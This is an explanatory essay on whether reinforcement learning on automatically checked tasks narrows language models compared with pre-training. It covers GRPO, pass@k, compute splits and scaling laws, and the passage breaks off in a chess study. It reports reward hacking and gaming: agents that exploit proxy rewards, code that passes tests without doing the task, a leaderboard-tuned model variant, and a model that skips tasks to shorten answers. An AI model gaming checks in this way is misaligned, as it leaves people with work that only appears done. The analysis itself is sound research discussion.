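# Over-optimisation on easily checked tasks as a limit on scaling post-training relative to pre-training

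## Pre-training, post-training and automatically checked rewards

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first pre-train it to predict the next word across a very large and varied body of writing. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it teaches the network to answer questions and carry out instructions. Until about 2024, post-training used little computing time compared with pre-training. It has since grown fast, mainly through reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. For some recent models, this training has taken more computing time than pre-training.

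Pre-training covers nearly every subject that people write about, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable tasks covers only those tasks. If the extra computing used for reinforcement learning mostly improves models on the tasks they were trained on, then benchmark scores overstate how much the models have improved in general, because many of those scores come from checkable tasks.

### Predicting the next token

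Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) formalises this as minimising the average loss, where the loss on each token is −log *p* and *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred.

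This objective isn't specific to any subject, so its breadth comes from the text. A model can lower its loss on "the boiling point of ethanol is" by storing the figure, and on the last line of a proof by following the argument. Predicting the text of a court judgment takes some knowledge of the law and of how judges write. Each subject's share of training is roughly proportional to the amount of text about it, though developers adjust the proportions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, describes 23.8 trillion tokens of pre-training text, with special curation to preserve the mathematics, science and code.

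Pre-training produces the base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but simply continues whatever document it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated web text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and other topics. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

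### Three ways to post-train

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pre-training objective but changes the text. The model learns to answer questions and requests by predicting the tokens of good answers. Liu and colleagues point out that producing these answers is expensive, and that for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single correct answer to imitate. People find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer.

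Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those preferences. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. In the usual formula, a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then writes answers, and training shifts it towards those that score well. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, training too far towards high scores can teach the language model to exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore add a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model they started with.

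*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with a verification function. The model earns a fixed reward if the function accepts its answer, and zero otherwise. Lambert illustrates this with the sum of all primes below 20. The model works through the problem and puts its final answer in a marked box, and a short program extracts the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the program runs what the model wrote on inputs with known outputs. For example, a function for the Fibonacci numbers might have to return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

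The verifier is the program that checks the model's answer. An environment consists of a task, its verifier and any software the model acts in, and a rollout is one complete attempt at the task. Environments can be simple. Some of those in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) ask the model to spell a random word backwards or sort a list of words. A generator produces unlimited new problems, and the verifier returns 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Larger projects run many environments side by side. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a sandbox that runs code against unit tests, a checker that compares mathematical answers symbolically and numerically, and, for free-form writing, another language model acting as judge, which stretches the meaning of "verifiable".

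*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of a learned reward model to fool as the method's main advantage. The one failure it leaves open is an answer that passes the check without being right. Lambert's Fibonacci example comes close to this. His solution passes all three tests, but it calls itself twice at every step, so it would not finish computing the hundredth number within a lifetime. The verifier for the primes doesn't check the method either, so a lucky guess of 77 earns the same reward as a correct derivation.

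### One step of RLVR

A reward of 1 or 0 does not yet tell the trainer how to change the model. Most current methods work this out by comparing attempts at the same problem with one another. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 of them in that work. Each answer receives a score, and the trainer converts the score into an advantage:

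advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The trainer assigns each token in an answer that answer's advantage. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and repeats the cycle with the updated model.

Suppose that the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The mean score is 2/8, or 0.25. With scores of 0 and 1 the standard deviation has a simple form, √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G* for *k* successes among *G* attempts, which here comes to √12/8, about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Two pushes of 1.73 exactly balance six of 0.58. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

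| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When the model rarely solves a problem, each success has a large effect on the update, but there are few successes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the update for a problem equals the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the correct attempts and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. Other things equal, the model therefore learns most from problems it gets right half the time.

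The model learns nothing from groups at either end of the table, where all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed. Every score then equals the mean, whether 0 or 1, so no attempt is better than any other and the eight rollouts leave the parameters unchanged. For a model that solves a problem with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. That is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, but about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick calculated from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a mathematics collection, that 44% of groups of eight would have identical scores. Some methods discard such groups.

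RLVR therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and those first successes usually come from pre-training. Agashe and colleagues, for example, trained a model to write Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that has little public code. Their starting model solved none of the test problems. After ordinary GRPO, even with partial credit for passing some of the tests, it wrote valid Q 89% of the time but solved only 5% of the problems. When they added worked examples to some of the early prompts and withdrew them as training went on, it solved 26%.

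### One attempt or many

A model's answers vary between attempts, so there are two natural ways to score it. pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does. Benchmarks report the average over their problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard way to estimate both. One generates *n* attempts, counts the correct ones, and calculates the probability that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* would all be wrong. The estimate of pass@k is one minus that probability.

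With two of the eight attempts above correct, pass@1 is 0.25. There are 70 ways to pick four attempts from the eight, and 15 of those contain only wrong attempts, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

The gap between the two measures can be wide. Chen and colleagues tested a model called Codex-S on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them in one attempt and 77.5% within a hundred attempts. Reaching the second figure requires a way to pick out a correct program from the hundred, and here the unit tests did that. Without the tests, picking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token solved 44.5% of the problems.

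Two models with the same pass@1 can also have very different pass@8 scores. Suppose one model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With eight attempts, the first still scores 0.5, while the second scores 0.996. Training the second model to succeed every time would double its pass@1 but barely change its pass@8. An RLVR reward scores each attempt separately, so the training directly optimises pass@1.

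### FLOPs and GPU-hours

Compute for pre-training and post-training is commonly compared in FLOPs or GPU-hours, and the two units give different results. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, so a FLOP count measures the arithmetic done. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains these models, however busy the chip is.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses a rule of thumb to estimate FLOPs in both stages. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* FLOPs to generate a token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and about 6*N* to train on one. Training takes three times as many because it also involves working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them on any one token, so *N* here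 is 23.4 billion. Pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

In reinforcement learning, a model with *N* parameters first generates each token and then trains on it, which takes 2*N* + 6*N* = 8*N* arithmetic operations. Generation is a quarter of this arithmetic but takes most of the time. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, timed the stages for an eight-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. An average step lasted 185 seconds, of which generation took 134 and the training update 31.

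Generating rollouts is slow because a model writes one token at a time. When it trains on a finished text it can process all the tokens together, but it must finish each token of a rollout before starting the next. For each new token the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this traffic, rather than the arithmetic, as the main constraint. Generating many rollouts at once lets them share some of this fetching, but long rollouts delay the rest. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model whose rollouts averaged over 14,000 tokens, reports using 20 machines for generation and 8 for training the 32-billion-parameter version. The training machines still spent three quarters of their time waiting for data.

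Work on reinforcement learning often states its budgets in GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), for example, describes a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Developers pay for GPU-hours, but a new chip does far more in an hour than an old one, and reinforcement learning does less arithmetic per hour than pre-training on the same chip. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) cautions that in his own comparison of recent models, reinforcement learning accounts for a smaller share of the FLOPs than of the GPU-hours.

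The timings from Iso and colleagues give a rough idea of how much smaller the RL share, the fraction of all training compute that goes to reinforcement learning, is in FLOPs than in GPU-hours. If pre-training and reinforcement learning took equal GPU-hours, and the training update ran as efficiently as pre-training, the RL share would be 50% in GPU-hours and only about 20% in FLOPs.

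## What it would mean to over-optimise a model on checkable tasks

The over-optimisation claim is that once reinforcement learning exceeds some share of training compute, using more compute for it improves a model's general ability less than using the same amount for extra pre-training would. General ability here means performance across all the tasks people value, whether or not a program can check them.

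Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came close to this claim in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He argued that developers never had to choose their pre-training data, because they used everything, but that they do have to choose environments for reinforcement learning. He suspected that they take ideas for these from the evaluations they want a new model to do well on. If models also generalise poorly, that could explain why they pass hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but later has a less successful career than a student who did well after 100 hours.

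Patel wondered whether pre-training is very different from reinforcement learning. It may be like 10,000 hours of practice in every subject at once, and its breadth may come from the quantity of data rather than from better generalisation. If so, reinforcement learning could also become broad once developers had built enough environments.

### Optimising against a proxy

The idea of over-optimisation is much older than RLVR. It goes back to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." and named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s. Reinforcement learning produced examples long before language models. In the Interconnects newsletter's *OpenAI's o3* (2025), Lambert recalls a simulated cheetah that was supposed to learn to run, but maximised its forward speed by turning cartwheels. In a boat-racing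 game, the trained agent circled a lagoon hitting targets for points and never finished the race.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation against the kind of reward models used in RLHF. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

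They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to each proxy. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, for instance, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, and by *d* = 5 the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the term *βd* becomes *β* log *d*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

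Better proxies postpone the decline, but they require much more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the divergence a reward model can safely support grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train it, and the attainable gain with the square root of that logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the safe divergence and raises the gain by about 40%.

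This history applies only partly to checkable tasks. Gao and colleagues scored the same answers in two ways, and the proxy scores were inaccurate. A verifier that compares a number with the known answer to a maths problem makes few such mistakes. The weak proxy in the claim about RLVR is the selection of tasks, which stands in for everything else people want from a model. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert separates over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. Narrowing need not involve either problem, because a model can get better at maths problems it has never seen, by a good measure, without getting better at anything else.

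### Five meanings and some hard cases

People use "over-optimised" for at least five different conditions, and each would show up in a different observation.

| Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Weak transfer | Scores rise a lot on the kinds of task in training and little on other kinds |
| Losses elsewhere | Scores on some untrained tasks fall below those of the model before training |
| Reward hacking | Attempts pass the verifier, but a closer look finds that they did not do the task |
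| Benchmark fitting | The score on a public benchmark is well above the score on new problems of the same kind and difficulty |
| Less variety | Repeated attempts become more alike, and pass@1 rises while pass@k for large *k* stays flat or falls |

Of these conditions, only weak transfer and losses elsewhere count as narrowing, meaning a growing gap between trained and untrained tasks. The others can occur without such a gap, and benchmark fitting can occur even without a checkable task. Lambert's lecture describes how Meta launched its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025 with second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Meta had entered a special version whose long, enthusiastic, emoji-filled answers appealed to voters. The public version later ranked far lower.

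Less variety in a model's outputs may be harmless to a user who wants one right answer, but it matters more for further training, because the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail.

Even when a model has clearly become worse at something, the cause can be hard to identify. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing after putting most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, as Futurism reported in *Regression to Mean*. Reinforcement learning on code might have damaged the model's prose, but neglect of writing would have had the same result. Altman described a trade-off over limited resources, which fits neglect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Telling damage from neglect would require comparing the same model's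 prose before and after the reinforcement learning.

If reinforcement learning makes a model better at proving theorems without making it worse at writing or anything else, and its proofs are correct, the only remaining objection is weak transfer to other tasks. Weak transfer is hardly a defect in the model, which is now more useful to mathematicians and as useful as before to everyone else. It counts against the training only if the same compute could have produced something better, so the claim of over-optimisation has to be a comparison with pre-training.

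Code that passes every test but that nobody would want to maintain is harder to classify. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Four maintainers of three such projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests, as The Decoder reported in *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between reviewers. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR states its scores relative to that figure.

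METR asked the maintainers for the main reason they refused each change, and how to interpret a refusal depends on that reason. If the change did not fix the problem, or broke other code, it passed the check without doing the task. If it fixed the problem clumsily and the developer had asked only for a working fix, the poor style is a case of weak transfer from passing tests to writing good code. But if the developer wanted code fit to merge, the tests were an inadequate verifier.

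Gavin Leech (2025), in *AI in 2025*, an essay accompanying a yearly review of AI safety research, tried to put numbers on several of these conditions at once. He divided the year's apparent progress into four parts:

- real improvement in general capability
- hidden contamination, meaning that test material had leaked into the training data
- "benchmaxxing", or mastering a small set of fixed examples
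- "usemaxxing", or mastering a small set of narrow tasks through reinforcement learning

Leech gave each of the four parts 25%, "with low confidence", and had no measurements behind the figures. An equal split is what someone would choose if they could not rank the four. Usemaxxing is another name for weak transfer, and a model that has mastered a narrow but useful task is better at that task, so the split does not mean that three quarters of the progress was illusory.

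### The transfer ratio

Weak transfer and losses can share one scale:

transfer ratio = gain on untrained tasks ÷ gain on trained tasks

Suppose reinforcement learning on code raises a model's score from 40% to 60% on coding tasks and from 50% to 54% on a mixture of untrained tasks. The transfer ratio is the second gain divided by the first, or 4/20 = 0.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that both scores rose by the same amount, and a negative ratio would mean that the score on untrained tasks fell.

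The ratio of a model's gain on other tasks to its gain on the tasks it was trained on varies widely among real models. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepScaleR, a small model trained on maths, gained 5.1 points on maths and 1.7 on everything else, a ratio of 0.33. Another model, trained on code, gained 30.1 points on code and lost 23.3 elsewhere, a ratio of −0.77.

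The ratio is easy to misread because a single benchmark can account for most of it. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called the Transferability Index, which is based on relative gains, so a rise from 10% to 15% counts as 50%. One of the paper's models, trained on maths by reinforcement learning, had an index of 29.3% on tasks that need little reasoning. Most of that came from a benchmark of conversational questions, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%. The relative gains on the other three benchmarks were 9%, 1% and 14%, and without the conversational one the index would be about 5%.

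A small gain on the trained tasks also distorts the transfer ratio, because the ratio divides by that gain. One of the models that Huan and colleagues fine-tuned on worked solutions had a transfer ratio of 741.5% on other kinds of reasoning. Its average in maths had risen only from 27.7 to 32.3, and its coding had got worse. A jump from 10.7 to 69.3 on one planning benchmark accounted for the whole figure. A transfer ratio therefore means little without the two gains behind it and a list of the tasks.

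The list also matters because a ratio that mixes untrained tasks a program can check with untrained tasks it can't could hide a complete failure on the second kind. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, turned out to be good at working out where a photograph was taken, a skill that OpenAI had not explicitly trained, according to SemiAnalysis' *Distillation is better than RL for small models*. A program could check the answers to that task, so the result is little evidence of transfer to tasks such as giving advice or editing an essay. Outsiders seldom know which tasks were used to train commercial models.

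### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument for a limit runs as follows:

1. Post-training takes a growing share of training compute.
2. Its rewards cover mainly checkable tasks.
3. What it teaches transfers weakly to other tasks.
4. Many valuable tasks are not checkable.
5. Therefore, beyond some share, more post-training adds less general ability than more pre-training would.

The premise that RL takes a rising share of training compute could be checked against training budgets, and a flat or falling share would refute it, but companies publish few of the figures. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that post-training alone drove 18 months of gains at OpenAI, because the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. The same article adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training, so RL's share may not keep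 rising.

The premise that the rewards cover mainly checkable tasks is also empirical. Lambert judged in 2025 that the vast majority of the sub-tasks in o3's training were verifiable, but he was inferring this from outside OpenAI. He suspected from the model's odd hallucinations that language models had graded some of the rest. The premise would fail if a large part of reinforcement learning were spent on tasks that no program can check, and improved performance on them as dependably as it does in maths.

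Most of the dispute depends on the claim that training on checkable tasks transfers only weakly to uncheckable ones. To refute that claim, researchers would need to train a base model only on checkable tasks, then ask people to judge uncheckable work from the model before and after training, without knowing which version wrote it. Transfer ratios near 1 across several models and sizes would be enough. A single low ratio would not establish the claim, because transfer can vary with the training method. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning transferred much better than fine-tuning on the same maths problems.

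The premise about valuable tasks is partly a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much each task is worth. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) gives the example of recognising macrophages, a type of immune cell, on slides prepared in one particular laboratory's way. A program could check the answers against a set of labelled slides, but Patel argues that nobody would profit from building a separate training pipeline for this and every other small task in the laboratory's working day. Many tasks may therefore be checkable in principle but never become training environments. The premise would be false if most paid work had cheap, reliable verifiers.

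Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because none of them is about the gains from more pre-training. Leech estimates that in 2025 post-training was about 30 times more efficient than pre-training at the margin. If that figure describes gains on trained tasks, a transfer ratio of 0.1 would still make reinforcement learning three times as efficient as pre-training on untrained tasks. Sutskever also expects pre-training to run out of data. However, reinforcement learning may become less efficient as tasks get longer. Toby Ord calculates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that a long rollout yields less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens.

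Developers could also test the conclusion directly by training several models with the same total compute but different RL shares, then comparing them on tasks none of them had trained on. If the model with the largest RL share did best every time, there would be no limit within the range tested, however low that model's transfer ratio.

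## How training compute is divided, and what more post-training buys

Few developers publish how they divide their compute between the stages of training. Lambert put together figures for three models, comparing the GPU-hours that each one's reinforcement learning took with the GPU-hours of its own pre-training:

| Model | Pre-training GPU-hours | RL GPU-hours | RL ÷ pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
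| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 (estimate) |

Press accounts of Reflection's announcements support the figures for Beam. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that post-training used 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters*, reports that pre-training used 6,144 chips for under four weeks and post-training used 10,000, which would lower the ratio to about 1.6. Deutscher also describes a mid-training stage, not counted in the ratio, in which Reflection extended the length of text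 the model could handle and improved its reasoning.

The figure for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is less certain. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) confirms the model's size and credits its gains partly to "a large, unified RL run". The hardware figures are Lambert's. The company said only that pre-training took under three days, so he had to estimate the number of chips, at about 1,500. If it used 3,000, the ratio would fall to 2. The ratio is high mainly because pre-training was so short. Inkling used about a sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam for reinforcement learning, and about a thirty-seventh as many for pre-training.

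The ratios of reinforcement learning to pre-training would be smaller in FLOPs than in chip time. If the stage timings that Iso and colleagues measured on a small model applied here, Beam's ratio would fall from 1.7 to about 0.4 and Inkling's from 4 to about 0.9. As a separate check, at 8*N* FLOPs per token in reinforcement learning and 6*N* in pre-training, Beam's 100 million rollouts would have to average nearly 180,000 tokens each to match the FLOPs used to pre-train on 23.8 trillion tokens. At least for these models, reinforcement learning has therefore overtaken pre-training in chip time, but probably not yet in FLOPs.

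Company-wide estimates don't show how compute is divided for a single model. Lambert reproduces one by SemiAnalysis for the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI, in which pre-training falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates. The final ratio of almost 8 to 1 need not hold for any single model, because a company can pre-train one base model and post-train it repeatedly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

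The shift toward post-training came late and unevenly. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described spending on reinforcement learning as "generally small" next to pre-training. In January 2026, it estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, and that Google had probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro by its launch.

### Why developers moved compute into post-training

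Increasing post-training at first improved models more per unit of added compute than increasing pre-training did, because post-training started so small. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had previously received about 100 times as much pre-training compute as post-training compute. Around September 2024, researchers found techniques for training models to reason at length. With these techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. For a model with 100 units of pre-training compute and one of post-training, tripling post-training takes two more units, compared with 200 for tripling pre-training.

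Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, illustrates the saving with rough figures for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training the model and $2 million on post-training it, the newer post-training techniques would have achieved the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark. It names coding and search as tasks where GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5. A program can often check the results of these tasks, so the saving may be smaller on other tasks.

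This is how GPT-5 probably came to use less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but a larger model takes longer to run in the training environments. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments, with Anthropic ahead in coding and customers expecting a GPT-5. OpenAI also needed post-training data that took time to collect.

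Increasing post-training could not keep adding so little to total compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at a hundredth of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months. Tripling post-training at that point would double total training compute. For a model with Beam's ratio, the same tripling would multiply total GPU-hours by about 2.3. Whether further reinforcement learning is worthwhile therefore depends on how much it improves a model compared with using the same compute for pre-training.

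### The S-shaped curve

On the trained kind of task, researchers can predict the improvement fairly well. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*mid ÷ *C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and *R*₀ is the pass rate before that training. *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

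A model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and *B* = 1, scores about 24% at a tenth of *C*mid, 40% at *C*mid, about 56% at ten times *C*mid, and just under 60% at a hundred times. The tenfold increases on either side of *C*mid add about 16 points each, and the next adds about 3.

The middle of such a curve is close to a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Microsoft AI (2026) reports "long, log-linear performance improvement" from the reinforcement learning recipe behind its MAI-Thinking-1 model. A straight line is encouraging for a developer who can afford the next tenfold increase, but the developer can't tell where the ceiling is until a run is long enough to start levelling off.

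### Does reinforcement learning scale badly?

Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that even on the straight part of the curve, scores improve little for the compute used. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Both charts plot the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. The first chart varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the second varies the compute the model uses to think about each answer. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each chart appears to span a factor of 100.

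Over that range, more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from training was roughly half as large, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. This is consistent with a later OpenAI chart that extends to o3, in which the score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

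Ord also argued that most of the benefit comes from longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning somewhat improved o1's answers at a fixed reasoning length, but it also enabled the model to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. The developer pays for training once, whereas the longer reasoning adds a cost each time the model answers a question.

He then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. By earlier estimates, a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance as much as a thousandfold increase in the compute used for thinking. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does (six rather than three), its compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation.

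That last step is the weakest because it combines two rough exchange rates, and a small error in an exponent greatly changes the result. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases in compute as thinking does, rather than twice as many, the millionfold increase would shrink to about thirty-thousandfold.

Ord's point about costs is more secure. He estimates that going from o1 to o3 multiplied reinforcement learning by ten, but raised the total training cost only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached parity with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that one more tenfold increase would end cheap scaling. Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab have since used more GPU-hours for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, so developers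 evidently still find it worth paying for when it adds substantially to the total cost.

Readers raised several objections to Ord's argument. One pointed out that a fixed disadvantage in efficiency cannot make reinforcement learning's line less steep. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training for the same gain, its line would be further to the right on the logarithmic scale but have the same slope. The slope drops only if reinforcement learning becomes less efficient as it proceeds.

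Rollouts that get longer during training would have that effect, and Ord worked out how large it might be. The answers of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, grew steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That would halve the slope relative to pre-training. Ord's own figures imply that reinforcement learning needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pre-training for the same gain, while the objector guessed between one and a half and two times as many. A gain that takes 100 times more pre-training compute would then take a million times more reinforcement learning compute on Ord's figures, and 1,000 to 10,000 times more on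 the objector's. The objector also expected the slope to improve as companies spent more on training tasks, since part of the problem may be that models fit too closely to a limited set of them.

Another reader objected that thinking longer only helps up to a limit, and that reinforcement learning raises that limit. The reader argued that GPT-4 would still fall short of GPT-5 if both were given the same huge amount of thinking. Ord largely agreed, but replied that users still have to pay for the long reasoning to get this benefit.

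Reflection used reinforcement learning partly to shorten Beam's reasoning. Marshall reports that the company penalised the model for unnecessary tokens. Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's chief technology officer, said that a model under a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up takes fewer tokens than working. According to Antonoglou, the model needed a very large amount of reinforcement learning to learn to solve tasks while staying brief. Some of Beam's 7.1 million GPU-hours therefore went into answering with fewer tokens, and a benchmark that counts only correct answers would not measure that gain.

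Another reply is that the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning (RL), even when high, is weak evidence of how efficiently RL improves a model in general. For abilities that either pre-training or RL can teach, the best split might give RL only 5% of compute. Developers might still give it 70%, because some valuable skills can be learned only in an environment and because pre-training text will run out.

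### A scaling law for both stages

Khatri and colleagues took the base model as given, and Ord compared pre-training and post-training through a third quantity. Measuring the trade-off directly means training many models with different splits of the same compute, which is very expensive for language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it in chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

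Shen and colleagues pre-trained small language models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in chess games that people had played on the website Lichess in 2022. The models' vocabulary of 81 tokens covers only chess. Four tokens encode each move: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for special cases such as check or castling.

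They then fine-tuned each model on 33,000 chess puzzles with artificial reasoning. To make a chain of thought for a puzzle, they sampled continuations from a pre-trained model and merged those that began with the same moves into a tree. They then wrote out the tree branch by branch, followed by the correct line of play. The models learned from these examples to explore several continuations, in chess moves instead of words, before choosing one.

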